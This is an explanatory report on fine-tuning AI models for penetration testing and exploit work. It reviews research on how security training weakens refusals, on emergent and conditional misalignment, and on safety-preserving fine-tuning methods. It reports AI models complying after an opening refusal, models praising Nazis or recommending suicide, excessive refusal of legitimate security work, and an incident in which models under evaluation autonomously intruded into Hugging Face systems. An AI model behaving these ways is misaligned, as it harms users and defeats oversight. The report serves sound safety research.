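# Defining unsafe behaviour for AI models fine-tuned for offensive security work

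## Offensive security work and why refusal training obstructs it

Offensive security means attacking computer systems with permission in order to find and fix their weaknesses. Penetration testers break into a client's network and report how they did it. Exploit writers turn a suspected software flaw into a working attack, and malware analysts take hostile programs apart to learn what they do. All of them now use AI models, but developers have trained those models to refuse much of what they ask for. One response is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Whoever fine-tunes a model for this work has to decide what it should still refuse, because refusing everything about hacking would block the work itself.

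### What the work consists of

A penetration test is an attack on a set of systems, carried out with their owner's permission and ending in a report to the owner. This permission is called authorization, and the systems and actions it covers are the scope. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, divides a test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals and management gives written approval, before anyone touches a system. During discovery, testers collect addresses and software versions and compare them with databases of known flaws, and then they attack. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends in a document that lists the flaws, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

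Suppose a client gives its testers only a range of internet addresses. The testers read the client's public web pages, scan the range, break into one badly configured machine and use it to reach others that are invisible from outside. A scanner could have flagged the first machine as a possible problem, but the test shows how far an intruder can get from there and whether the client's staff notice. Because the attacks are real, they can also damage the systems. NIST warns that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Tests are also costly. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 15 tools that automate testing with language models and found that researchers usually gave this cost as their reason for automating it.

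An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend, and a proof of concept is a minimal exploit written to show that a flaw is real. Defenders need exploits because a reported flaw may not exist. In May 2025 someone reported a serious bug in curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. The report looked credible and came with a proof of concept and debugger output. But the function it described did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake, LWN reported from a talk by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. Stenberg said the report had taken far too much time. He has since written on the blog daniel.haxx.se that reports to curl have improved a great deal. A maintainer still has to find out which ones are true.

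Automated searches for flaws run into the same problem. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read 14 programs looking for repeats of known mistakes. The agents reported 2,933 suspected flaws. When the system tried to trigger them in running software, it found evidence for 644. The rest were not all false alarms, since some could not be tested at all, but nobody could have told the real flaws from the false alarms by reading the code alone.

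Exploits are also useful for testing repairs. A Java library called plexus-utils had a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. The project fixed this in 2016 by checking that each file's path began with the folder's path. But the check compared the paths as plain text, so files in a neighbouring folder whose name started the same way still passed, and the gap stayed open for more than nine years. Rerunning the original exploit would not have revealed the gap, but a different exploit did. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with two AI agents. One writes an exploit, the other patches the program, and the first then attacks the patch. Across 101 publicly catalogued flaws, the attacking agent found another working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked its first. Wu and colleagues require that the exploit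 fail on the patched program and work again once the patch is removed, because otherwise a program that no longer runs would pass as repaired.

Users who only install a patch are often less able to judge it. Over 70% of the security patches examined in *PoCEvolve* (2026) contain no test files.

Malware analysis means taking apart hostile software to learn what it does and how to detect it. In December 2025, the US agencies CISA and NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre published *BRICKSTORM Backdoor*, an analysis of 11 samples of the BRICKSTORM program from victim organizations. The program gave attackers access to one victim's network from April 2024 until at least September 2025. The analysts worked out how it reinstalls itself after a disruption and disguises its traffic as ordinary web traffic, and they published detection rules that any organization can run on its own machines.

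All of this is dual-use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of Metasploit, a standard penetration-testing tool that criminals also use. Similarly, an analyst studying BRICKSTORM and an attacker who wants to write similar malware both need to know how the program hides.

### How a model learns to refuse

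A refusal occurs when a model declines a request that it classifies as unsafe. Developers usually teach a model to refuse by writing a policy and then training the model on human and synthetic examples that follow it, as *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two stages of OpenAI's safety training. In the first, a reasoning model receives a risky prompt with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the new model on the rest, with the policy text removed from the prompt so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which graders score the model's answers and training makes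 high-scoring answers more likely. In the older form of this training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

A yes-or-no boundary is weak because the wording of a request can decide the outcome. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, then refused to give the same information when the request was phrased slightly more suspiciously. Linder and colleagues saw this in security too. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their preamble. Both asked the model to collect credentials from cloud storage and delete the logs. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

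For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores an answer's helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A very helpful but clearly unsafe answer (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0) gets a reward of 0. A general overview that breaks no rule (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1) gets 0.6, so the model learns to give overviews where it would once have refused. Yuan and colleagues report better safety on dual-use prompts and more helpful answers overall. But this does little for exploit writers if the policy counts a working exploit as unsafe, because they can't use an overview to test whether a patch holds.

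Hosted models often have a further layer, a classifier: a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them.

### Why security teams train their own models

One reason to fine-tune a model for security work is to make it more skilled. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) continued the training of an open model on 11.7 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, most of it about security, and then on curated material that included write-ups of penetration tests. They then fine-tuned it on 266,000 synthetic conversations about security tasks. The resulting model scored up to 5.59 points higher than comparable models on security benchmarks. Cisco and Trend Micro have released similar models. RedSage has 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a large general model may well have more security knowledge. But large models usually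 run on someone else's computers, and Suryanto and colleagues cite the risk of exposing sensitive data as a reason to build a model that runs locally.

Penetration testers worry about confidentiality because a useful prompt may contain a map of the client's network or a working password. *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (Bessa, Claro and colleagues, 2026) describes models fine-tuned to write attack scripts for Windows and kept local for privacy. The team, from a Lisbon university and a security company, needed only one graphics processor for the training.

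The third motive is to avoid refusals, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The intruder turned out to be models that OpenAI was evaluating at the time (OpenAI, 2026). Before anyone at Hugging Face knew this, its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune without the developer's supervision. They ran it on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log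 stayed there, and it did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face added that none of this is an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### The conflict

Fine-tuning changes the same numerical weights that hold everything else a model has learned, including its refusals, and often has side effects. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on even harmless material, such as customer-support conversations, can make a model worse at handling private information. To prevent a loss of general knowledge, the RedSage team mixed general educational text into its security training data.

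Protecting refusals is harder, because somebody must first decide which refusals deserve protection. Safety-preserving fine-tuning adds a skill to a model while trying to keep its earlier safe behaviour. It therefore needs some working idea of safe behaviour, often in the form of a safety set, which contains the prompts that the method tries to keep the model refusing. Ordinary safety training treats hacking requests as harmful. In the OpenAI tests, cybersecurity prompts fell under "illicit wrongdoing", alongside biological risks. If a security team borrows a safety set built on that view, and the set contains a request for a proof of concept, then the better the method works, the more firmly the model will refuse requests like this, which the team wants it to fulfil. Refusing a request that deserves help is called a false refusal.

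If a team ignores safety during fine-tuning, the model may instead lose refusals that the team never meant to change, including ones that have nothing to do with computers. This could lead to false compliance, where the model helps with requests it should have refused. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that Cisco's security model for reasoning tasks, which had no dedicated safety training, passed only 54.25% of the safety tests when it ran without standing instructions.

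A high refusal rate on malicious requests does not show that a model answers legitimate ones either. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) reports that an earlier Cisco model, paired with a classifier, rejected 99% of malicious test requests. A model that rejected every security question, including those a tester asks daily, could score just as well. Irregular considers some false refusals and some harmful answers inevitable under any policy, so a developer has to weigh one against the other. To do that, the developer must first decide which refusals are false.

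### A testing firm and its rules

A small penetration-testing firm whose clients include a hospital might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on the firm's past work and run it on its own machines. No outside developer would review the firm's requests or block the model's answers. Before its testers start using the model, the firm would have to write down what the model may never do, both to guide the fine-tuning and to test the result.

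A tester might ask for a working exploit for a known flaw in the gateway that the hospital's staff use to log in from home. The firm can base its rule on the content of the request, for example by allowing exploits and forbidding ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Export-control law takes roughly this approach with its category of intrusion software, which evades or defeats a device's protections to take data or run outside instructions. Both a tester's exploit and a criminal's can fit this definition, and their code may be identical.

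The rule can also depend on the user's authorization. A request that is routine work under the hospital's signed approval is preparation for a crime if the contract ended last month. The model can read the request but cannot see the contract, and anyone can type a sentence claiming permission. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) calls refusal "context-poor" when the model has only the prompt text. Developers of hosted models can partly make up for this with verified access, loosening safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. The testing firm already knows its own staff, so its difficulty is connecting each request to a particular client's permission.

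A tester with a valid contract can still target the wrong machine. The gateway may belong to a supplier that never agreed to the test, or someone may have mistyped an address. NIST tells testers to verify, before they begin, that every public address on the client's list belongs to the client. The technology news site CTech, writing about the Hugging Face case, said the difference between defence and attack often lies in who issues a command, which system they control and what authority they have, rather than in the command itself.

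Last, the firm can consider what happens to the exploit after the model writes it. The exploit may go into the hospital's report. If the flaw is new, the firm may also tell the gateway's manufacturer privately so that a fix is ready before the flaw becomes public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. But even if the content, permission and target were all in order when the model wrote the code, a tester could later sell the exploit or post it online while thousands of other organizations still run the faulty gateway.

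## What training on security data does to a model's safety

A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its past penetration tests wants the model to improve at security and otherwise stay the same. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tested whether this is possible by fine-tuning seven open-weight models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses. Afterwards, all seven models answered more security questions correctly but were also easier to attack.

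### More skill and weaker safeguards

ElZemity and colleagues built their dataset from NIST standards, research papers, industry reports, the public catalogue of known software flaws and capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. They also included openly malicious material such as phishing campaigns, malware code and known exploits. They removed irrelevant material, rewrote the rest as instructions and responses, and sorted it into eight categories. Malware made up 35% of the records, and phishing and other social engineering made up 25%. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The team then added prompts meant to stress-test a model's safeguards, used two commercial models to polish the language, and checked another sample before packaging the dataset.

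The researchers scored safety using a list of the ten main weaknesses of AI applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. An automated tool tested 25 specific weaknesses with 11 attack techniques each, for a total of 275 attacks. One OpenAI model wrote the attacks and another judged the answers. Each fine-tuned model got a score from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure) in every category, including prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the text a model receives to change its behaviour. The researchers measured skill with CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge that comes in several lengths.

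| Model | Prompt injection score, before → after | CyberMetric, 80 questions (%) | CyberMetric, 10,000 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 → 0.40 | 5.00 → 53.75 | 4.80 → 19.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 → 0.25 | 78.75 → 81.94 | 74.82 → 88.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.30 | 43.75 → 73.75 | 54.09 → 66.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 → 0.35 | 38.75 → 82.50 | 36.00 → 50.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.15 | 81.25 → 92.50 | 71.25 → 88.50 |
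| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 → 0.25 | 42.50 → 78.75 | 43.28 → 59.79 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 → 0.20 | 75.00 → 90.00 | 66.10 → 74.82 |

After training on security data, every model's safety scores fell in all ten categories. Llama 3.1 8B reached the highest accuracy, 92.50% on the short version of CyberMetric, but lost the most resistance to prompt injection. Even in the category that held up best, attacks that make a model produce endless output, its score dropped from 0.94 to 0.40.

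The gains in skill are probably smaller than they look. Phi 3 Mini started at 5% on a multiple-choice test, far below what guessing should achieve, so the scoring software may have failed to read many of its answers. On the 2,000-question version of CyberMetric, ElZemity and colleagues measured 73.05% for Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* gives 85.1% on the same test for the ordinary chat version of the model, without security training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format.

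The losses in safety are too large to dismiss in the same way, but their cause is unclear. Every model was trained on the same mixture of malicious and legitimate material, and ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much each part contributed. A testing firm's records would contain exploits, but probably not phishing kits aimed at real victims. The training was also heavy, with ten passes through the dataset.

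Cisco's security models show that a model can be trained for security work and still refuse most harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, Cisco's first security chat model responded safely to 95%, compared with 62.75% for Meta's general-purpose chat model of the same size. Cisco's later reasoning model did poorly without a system prompt but responded safely to 93% with one.

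This does not necessarily refute CyberLLMInstruct. Cisco started from a base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse, so there were no refusals to lose. The reasoning model then learned from a mixture that included some safety examples. The 95% figure also comes from a test with standing instructions in place. Such instructions made a large difference to the reasoning model, so they may account for much of the 95% too. HarmBench also counts writing malware as a harm, so some of Cisco's passes may be refusals of legitimate security work.

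### Recognizing a harmful request and answering it anyway

When a fine-tuned model starts to comply with harmful requests, it may have lost the information that marks those requests as harmful, or the information may still be there but no longer affect the answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They fine-tuned three models that can write code, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then used a probe to look for that information.

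A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Tian and colleagues collected the numbers that the model computes at the last token of a prompt, before it begins to answer, for 300 harmful and 300 benign security requests. They trained the probe on most of this data and tested it on the rest. They measured its success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

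In the later layers of all three fine-tuned models, the AUC stayed above 0.97, close to its value before fine-tuning. Yet the models complied with 98.48%, 96.97% and 97.47% of 198 HarmBench requests for harmful code, so the information was still there but now rarely led to refusals. *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data could still recognize harmful prompts but had become more compliant in general.

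Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of a model, so their result does not prove that the original refusal mechanism survived intact. The result also depends on what the benchmark counts as harmful. The probe sorted requests by labels based on their text, so the experiment does not show that a model represents whether the person asking has a client's permission.

The damaged models also sometimes began with a refusal and then produced the harmful content anyway. After fine-tuning one model on harmful security examples, Tian and colleagues gave it 110 HarmBench requests and recorded how likely it was to open with a refusal. The model began by refusing and then produced the harmful content for 83 of the 110 requests, including 22 of the 32 where the probability of an opening refusal was at least 90%. A safety test that only looks for an apology at the start of an answer would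 count all of these as refusals. For this reason, the defence they later designed, SafeHold, trains a model on complete refusals.

They also tested whether harmful training data has to concern security to weaken a model's refusals there. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples each, using security datasets for two copies and general harmful requests for the third. All three became worse at refusing to write harmful code, but the copy trained on general requests complied most often on every benchmark, with rates of 98.48%, 91.63% and 97.19%. A developer therefore can't protect a model's behaviour in security just by keeping harmful security examples out of the training data. All three benchmarks consist of requests for harmful code, so the results don't show whether training on harmful security examples weakens refusals on other subjects.

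### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse less. A testing firm could therefore weaken its model's refusals even though it would not knowingly train on criminal requests. The effect can be fairly small with ordinary data, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safety Offset Learning* that it can also be large. They built a dataset in which a moderation model flagged no examples as harmful, and used it to fine-tune three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A judge model then rated answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help.

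On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on the specially built harmless data, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The three kinds of data ranked in the same order for the other two models, on this benchmark and on two others. The damage might go unnoticed in everyday use, because the fine-tuned Llama refused 3.5% of 200 ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning.

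Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk of training data depends both on its content and on how far the training moves the boundary between refusing and answering. This is a problem for offensive security firms that want fewer false refusals, because they move that boundary on purpose. Nobody knows whether a firm's ordinary records would have an effect of this size, since Wang and colleagues built their dataset to produce one, but a firm can't rule it out by screening its records for harmful content.

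Developers can also deliberately train refusals out of an open-weight model, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

### Insecure code and the teaching control

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, recounts that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

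Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models. One set learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a class on secure programming. Neither set became broadly misaligned. Since the second set learned from the same code as the misaligned models, only the requests can explain the difference between them. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on what the answer implies about the assistant. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program probably means harm, whereas a helpful assistant would write the same flawed code for a teacher who asked for it.

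How often the effect appears depends on the model and the questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training on insecure code led to misaligned answers about 20% of the time in OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. But the 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

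Schreiber and Goldstein ran a replication with GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking them to complete 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship after it was trained on secure code, but track the person down with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. The researchers counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure version, because any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse.

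The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. This size difference is only weak reassurance for security teams, which often fine-tune models with about 8 billion parameters, because *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter coding model as one of the two models in which Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work that found stronger misalignment from training in medicine and security than from training on insecure code.

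For a developer, Schreiber and Goldstein's most useful finding is that the models learned to write insecure code early in training and became misaligned later. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein made a single pass through 5,400 examples, while the CyberLLMInstruct models were trained with ten passes through about ten times as many. The longer training may have contributed to the drop in those models' safety scores, although the two studies used different safety tests.

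### Exploit data labelled as authorized

As a precaution modelled on the teaching control, a firm could state in every training example that the client has approved the test and wants the exploit. The model would then learn to write attacks for people with a legitimate reason to ask, much as the control models wrote insecure code for teachers. By this analogy, the statement should prevent most of the broad misbehaviour.

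In some respects exploit data is even safer than the insecure code in Betley and colleagues' harmful examples. Those examples involved deception, because the user wanted working software and got a hidden flaw. A tester who asks for an exploit and gets one has not been deceived, whether or not the example is labelled.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the precaution can fail. They repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1 and, like Betley and colleagues, got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they put the same questions into prompts that resembled the training data, with a remark about preparing class materials and a note that the purpose was legitimate, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. One answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds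 of prompt, so the wording alone did not cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

Users rarely say that a request is for a class, but a penetration-testing firm would state its authorization in nearly every prompt. If exploit data labelled as authorized affects a model the way the teaching data affected GPT-4.1, the firm's model would appear safe on a standard safety test but misbehave at work, where nearly every prompt resembles its training data.

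Adding harmless data does not reliably remove this misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples is enough to suppress it, but Dubiński and colleagues found that some can remain. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when its instructions asked for answers in a code template. Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked much better. With 10,000 helpful examples, the rate under the code template fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

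None of these experiments used exploits, and a flawed web program is a poor proxy for an attack on a hospital's login gateway. The label could also teach a model that a claim of permission is sufficient, because the model would see thousands of examples in which such a claim precedes a working exploit. That would be false compliance rather than emergent misalignment, and the standard questions about gender roles or getting rich quickly would not detect it.

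### Spillover from security to other harms

A firm that deliberately loosens a model's refusals about exploits would still want it to refuse requests for a bomb recipe. CyberLLMInstruct offers the most direct evidence on whether such a model would. One of the ten OWASP categories, misleadingly named "data and model poisoning", covered bias, toxic language, illegal activity, graphic content and threats to personal safety, most of which have little to do with computers. After the security training, Llama 3.1 8B's score in this category fell from 0.93 to 0.20, and Llama 2 70B's from 0.90 to 0.22. Training on that mixture therefore damaged safety outside security. But without a copy trained for equally long on an unrelated subject, such as law, we can't tell how much of the damage came from the security content and how much any fine-tuning would have caused.

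The way models work also gives some reason to expect spillover. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models use the same mechanism to generate different types of harmful response. The test was to remove weights chosen using harmful requests of one type, then measure the effect on requests of another type. If one mechanism produces many kinds of harm, training that makes it easier to trigger for malware might also make it easier to trigger for weapons. This is only an inference, because the experiment removed weights and involved no training on security data.

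A model that doesn't refuse requests can also have unintended problems. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, a kind of model that developers train to comply with every request so they can measure its abilities. This version sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this worse.

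Cisco's results are the main counterevidence. HarmBench covers hate speech, self-harm and fraud as well as malware, so a model could not score 95% on it while failing in most of those areas. It seems that a security model can refuse many other kinds of harmful request if its developer builds it from a base model and gives it suitable standing instructions. A firm that starts from a finished chat model has a further risk, because fine-tuning could weaken the refusals the model has already learned.

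None of the studies described here ran the simple experiment of fine-tuning one copy of a safety-trained model on legitimate exploits and penetration-test reports, fine-tuning another on the same amount of unrelated text, and comparing their refusals for each type of harm. The studies also mostly used small or older models, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger open-weight models that a firm could download today. For now, a firm would have to check its own model, with requests about bombs and self-harm as well as malware. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, it should make each request twice, once in plain words and once in the wording its testers use every day.

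## Fine-tuning methods that preserve safety and what each counts as safe

If a firm finds that security training has weakened its model's refusals, it can repeat the training with a method designed to protect them. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes the problem as improving a model on a dataset *D*, here the firm's own material, while keeping its existing behaviour on a set of harmful prompts *H*. This formulation assumes that every prompt in *H* is harmful, including any requests for exploits.

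Researchers have mainly tried mixing refusals into the training data, penalizing the model for drifting from its original answers, and restricting how the weights may change. Only some of these methods use a list of harmful prompts, and it is harder to tell which refusals the others protect.

### Mixing refusals into the training data

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make example answers to given requests more likely. Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For each token of an example answer, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave that token, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. The task loss *T* is the average loss over the firm's own examples.

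The simplest protection is to add harmful requests paired with refusals. If *S* is the average loss on the refusals and *p* is their share of the combined data, training minimizes

*L* = (1 − *p*) × *T* + *p* × *S*

The safety set here is the list of added requests, which anyone can read. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making such requests about 5% of the training data was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

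Training a model to give fewer harmful answers can also make it refuse harmless requests. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models on school mathematics with varying amounts of safety data, and fewer harmful answers generally came with more false refusals. The choice of safety data also mattered. A few examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again, possibly because the model learned the particular examples rather than the general boundary.

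*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on refusals alone refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts and 74–84% of harmless prompts worded like attempts to trick it. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts with suspicious wording to the training data reduced these rates to 14–17% and 30–51%. Compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from about 2–3% to 5–8%, a fairly small increase compared with the drop in refusals.

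In security, the same request could appear in both the harmful and harmless halves of such a mixture, so someone has to decide which answer the model learns.

Safety data can consist of harmless questions with ordinary helpful answers, without any refusals. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. To stop narrow training from causing broad misbehaviour, they mixed in such examples, equal to 5% of the training data. One of their harmful training sets paired innocent security questions with subtly dangerous advice. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it gave misaligned answers to 26.25% of general questions. Adding randomly chosen harmless data reduced this to 1.38%, but the share of incoherent answers rose from 19.38% to 26.05%.

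To choose better examples, Kaczér and colleagues gave each candidate a score

*s* = (*M* − *A*) / (*A* + *ε*)

where *M* is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the candidate's answer, *A* is the loss of an aligned model, and *ε* is a small number that keeps a tiny *A* from inflating the score. A high score means that the misaligned models found the answer much less likely. Many of the top candidates were refusals, and the researchers removed them because they made the model's general answers less coherent. With the remaining examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 1.26% of general questions and incoherent answers to 14.94%. It still gave bad security advice as often as before, which the researchers wanted, because they were looking for a method that leaves the narrow skill alone.

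This is encouraging for a security firm, since a safety dataset without refusals does not label exploits as safe or unsafe. But Kaczér and colleagues measured misaligned answers to innocent questions and did not test whether the model would still refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

### Penalizing drift from the original model

A developer can also protect a model's earlier behaviour by making it costly for the new answers to differ from the old ones. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If *q*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* in the original model and *p*(*v*) is its probability in the model under training, the divergence is

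*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln[*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training then minimizes *L* = *T* + *λD*, and the number *λ* sets the price of drifting.

Suppose the original model opens its answer to a request with a refusal 90% of the time and with help 10% of the time, and that each opening is a single token. *D* is 0 if training leaves these probabilities unchanged, 0.51 if it moves them to 50% each, and 1.76 if it swaps them.

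Kaczér and colleagues computed this penalty on the training examples, so the method uses the original model's behaviour on the firm's own data in place of a list of harmful prompts. If the firm starts from a chat model that refuses to write exploits, the penalty pulls the model back towards refusing the requests that the firm is training it to answer.

Their results suggest that the penalty can seriously limit what a model learns from fine-tuning. When the model was trained on dangerous security advice, the penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 26.25% to 2.04%, but it also reduced bad advice on security questions from 16.83% to 6.57%. In another test, the researchers gave the arithmetic symbols new meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the model to between 30% and 38% correct, but with the penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm when the task was answering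 questions in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.55% with it and 41.60% without.

The penalty seems to mainly block training that contradicts what the model already does, while leaving room for new knowledge. Training a model to write exploits may teach it new techniques, but it also contradicts the model's existing behaviour by getting it to answer requests it used to refuse. Kaczér and colleagues did not test a case like this.

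### Restricting changes to the weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a layer's original weights *W* and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*. The finished layer uses *W* + *U*, where the update *U* is the product *AB*ᵀ. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed correcting *U* after training, one layer at a time:

1. Subtract the weights of the base model, which can only continue text, from those of the chat model made from it. The difference, *V*, contains everything that chat and safety training changed.
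2. Compute *CU*, where *C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖ and ‖*V*‖ is the overall size of *V*. This weights each direction of the update by how strongly chat training changed the model in that direction.
3. Measure the cosine similarity of *U* and *CU*, which is 1 if they point the same way. If it falls below a threshold *τ*, replace *U* with *CU*. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

An exact projection onto the directions in *V* would use *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ instead of *C*. Hsu and colleagues found that the exact projection took about 250 times as long to compute as *C* and worked slightly less well.

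The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarize dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. The model then complied with 45.45% of harmful test requests. Safe LoRA reduced this to 8.79% by correcting seven layers, and the summaries were almost as good as before. In a model fine-tuned on about 50,000 harmless instructions, Safe LoRA reduced compliance from 86.67% to 6.67%. Mixing refusals into the training data reduced it only to 80%, but the researchers appear to have added just ten. Safe LoRA worked less well on Google's Gemma, where compliance fell from 93.33% to 32.42%.

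Hsu and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This test could miss models that apologize and then help anyway, as some that Tian and colleagues tested did. However, GPT-4's harmfulness ratings also improved, from 2.63 to 1.30 in the dialogue experiment, on a scale where 1 is safest.

Safe LoRA uses no prompts, so what it counts as safe is implicit in *V*, the difference between the weights of the aligned and base models. A firm that applies it to a Llama model inherits the refusals Meta trained into its chat model, including any about security, and has no list of them to inspect. Training a model to write exploits may also change its weights in directions that Safe LoRA then removes.

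A successor, *SafeMERGE* (2025), merges selected layers with those of a safer model. The paper also tests Safe LoRA on a Qwen model, taking the safe directions once from the usual comparison with the base model and once from a model trained on 500 safety examples. Most of the corrections were the same. If this holds more widely, changing the definition of safety would barely change the result, so a firm could not easily use such a method to protect refusals about ransomware while allowing exploits. But the comparison covered only one model and did not look at security separately.

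### SafeHold: eight prompts and one refusal

SafeHold, the defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, combines refusal training with a KL penalty. Tian and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on data that customers submit, some of whom may want a model that writes malware. The company therefore chooses the safety set, and the customer cannot change it.

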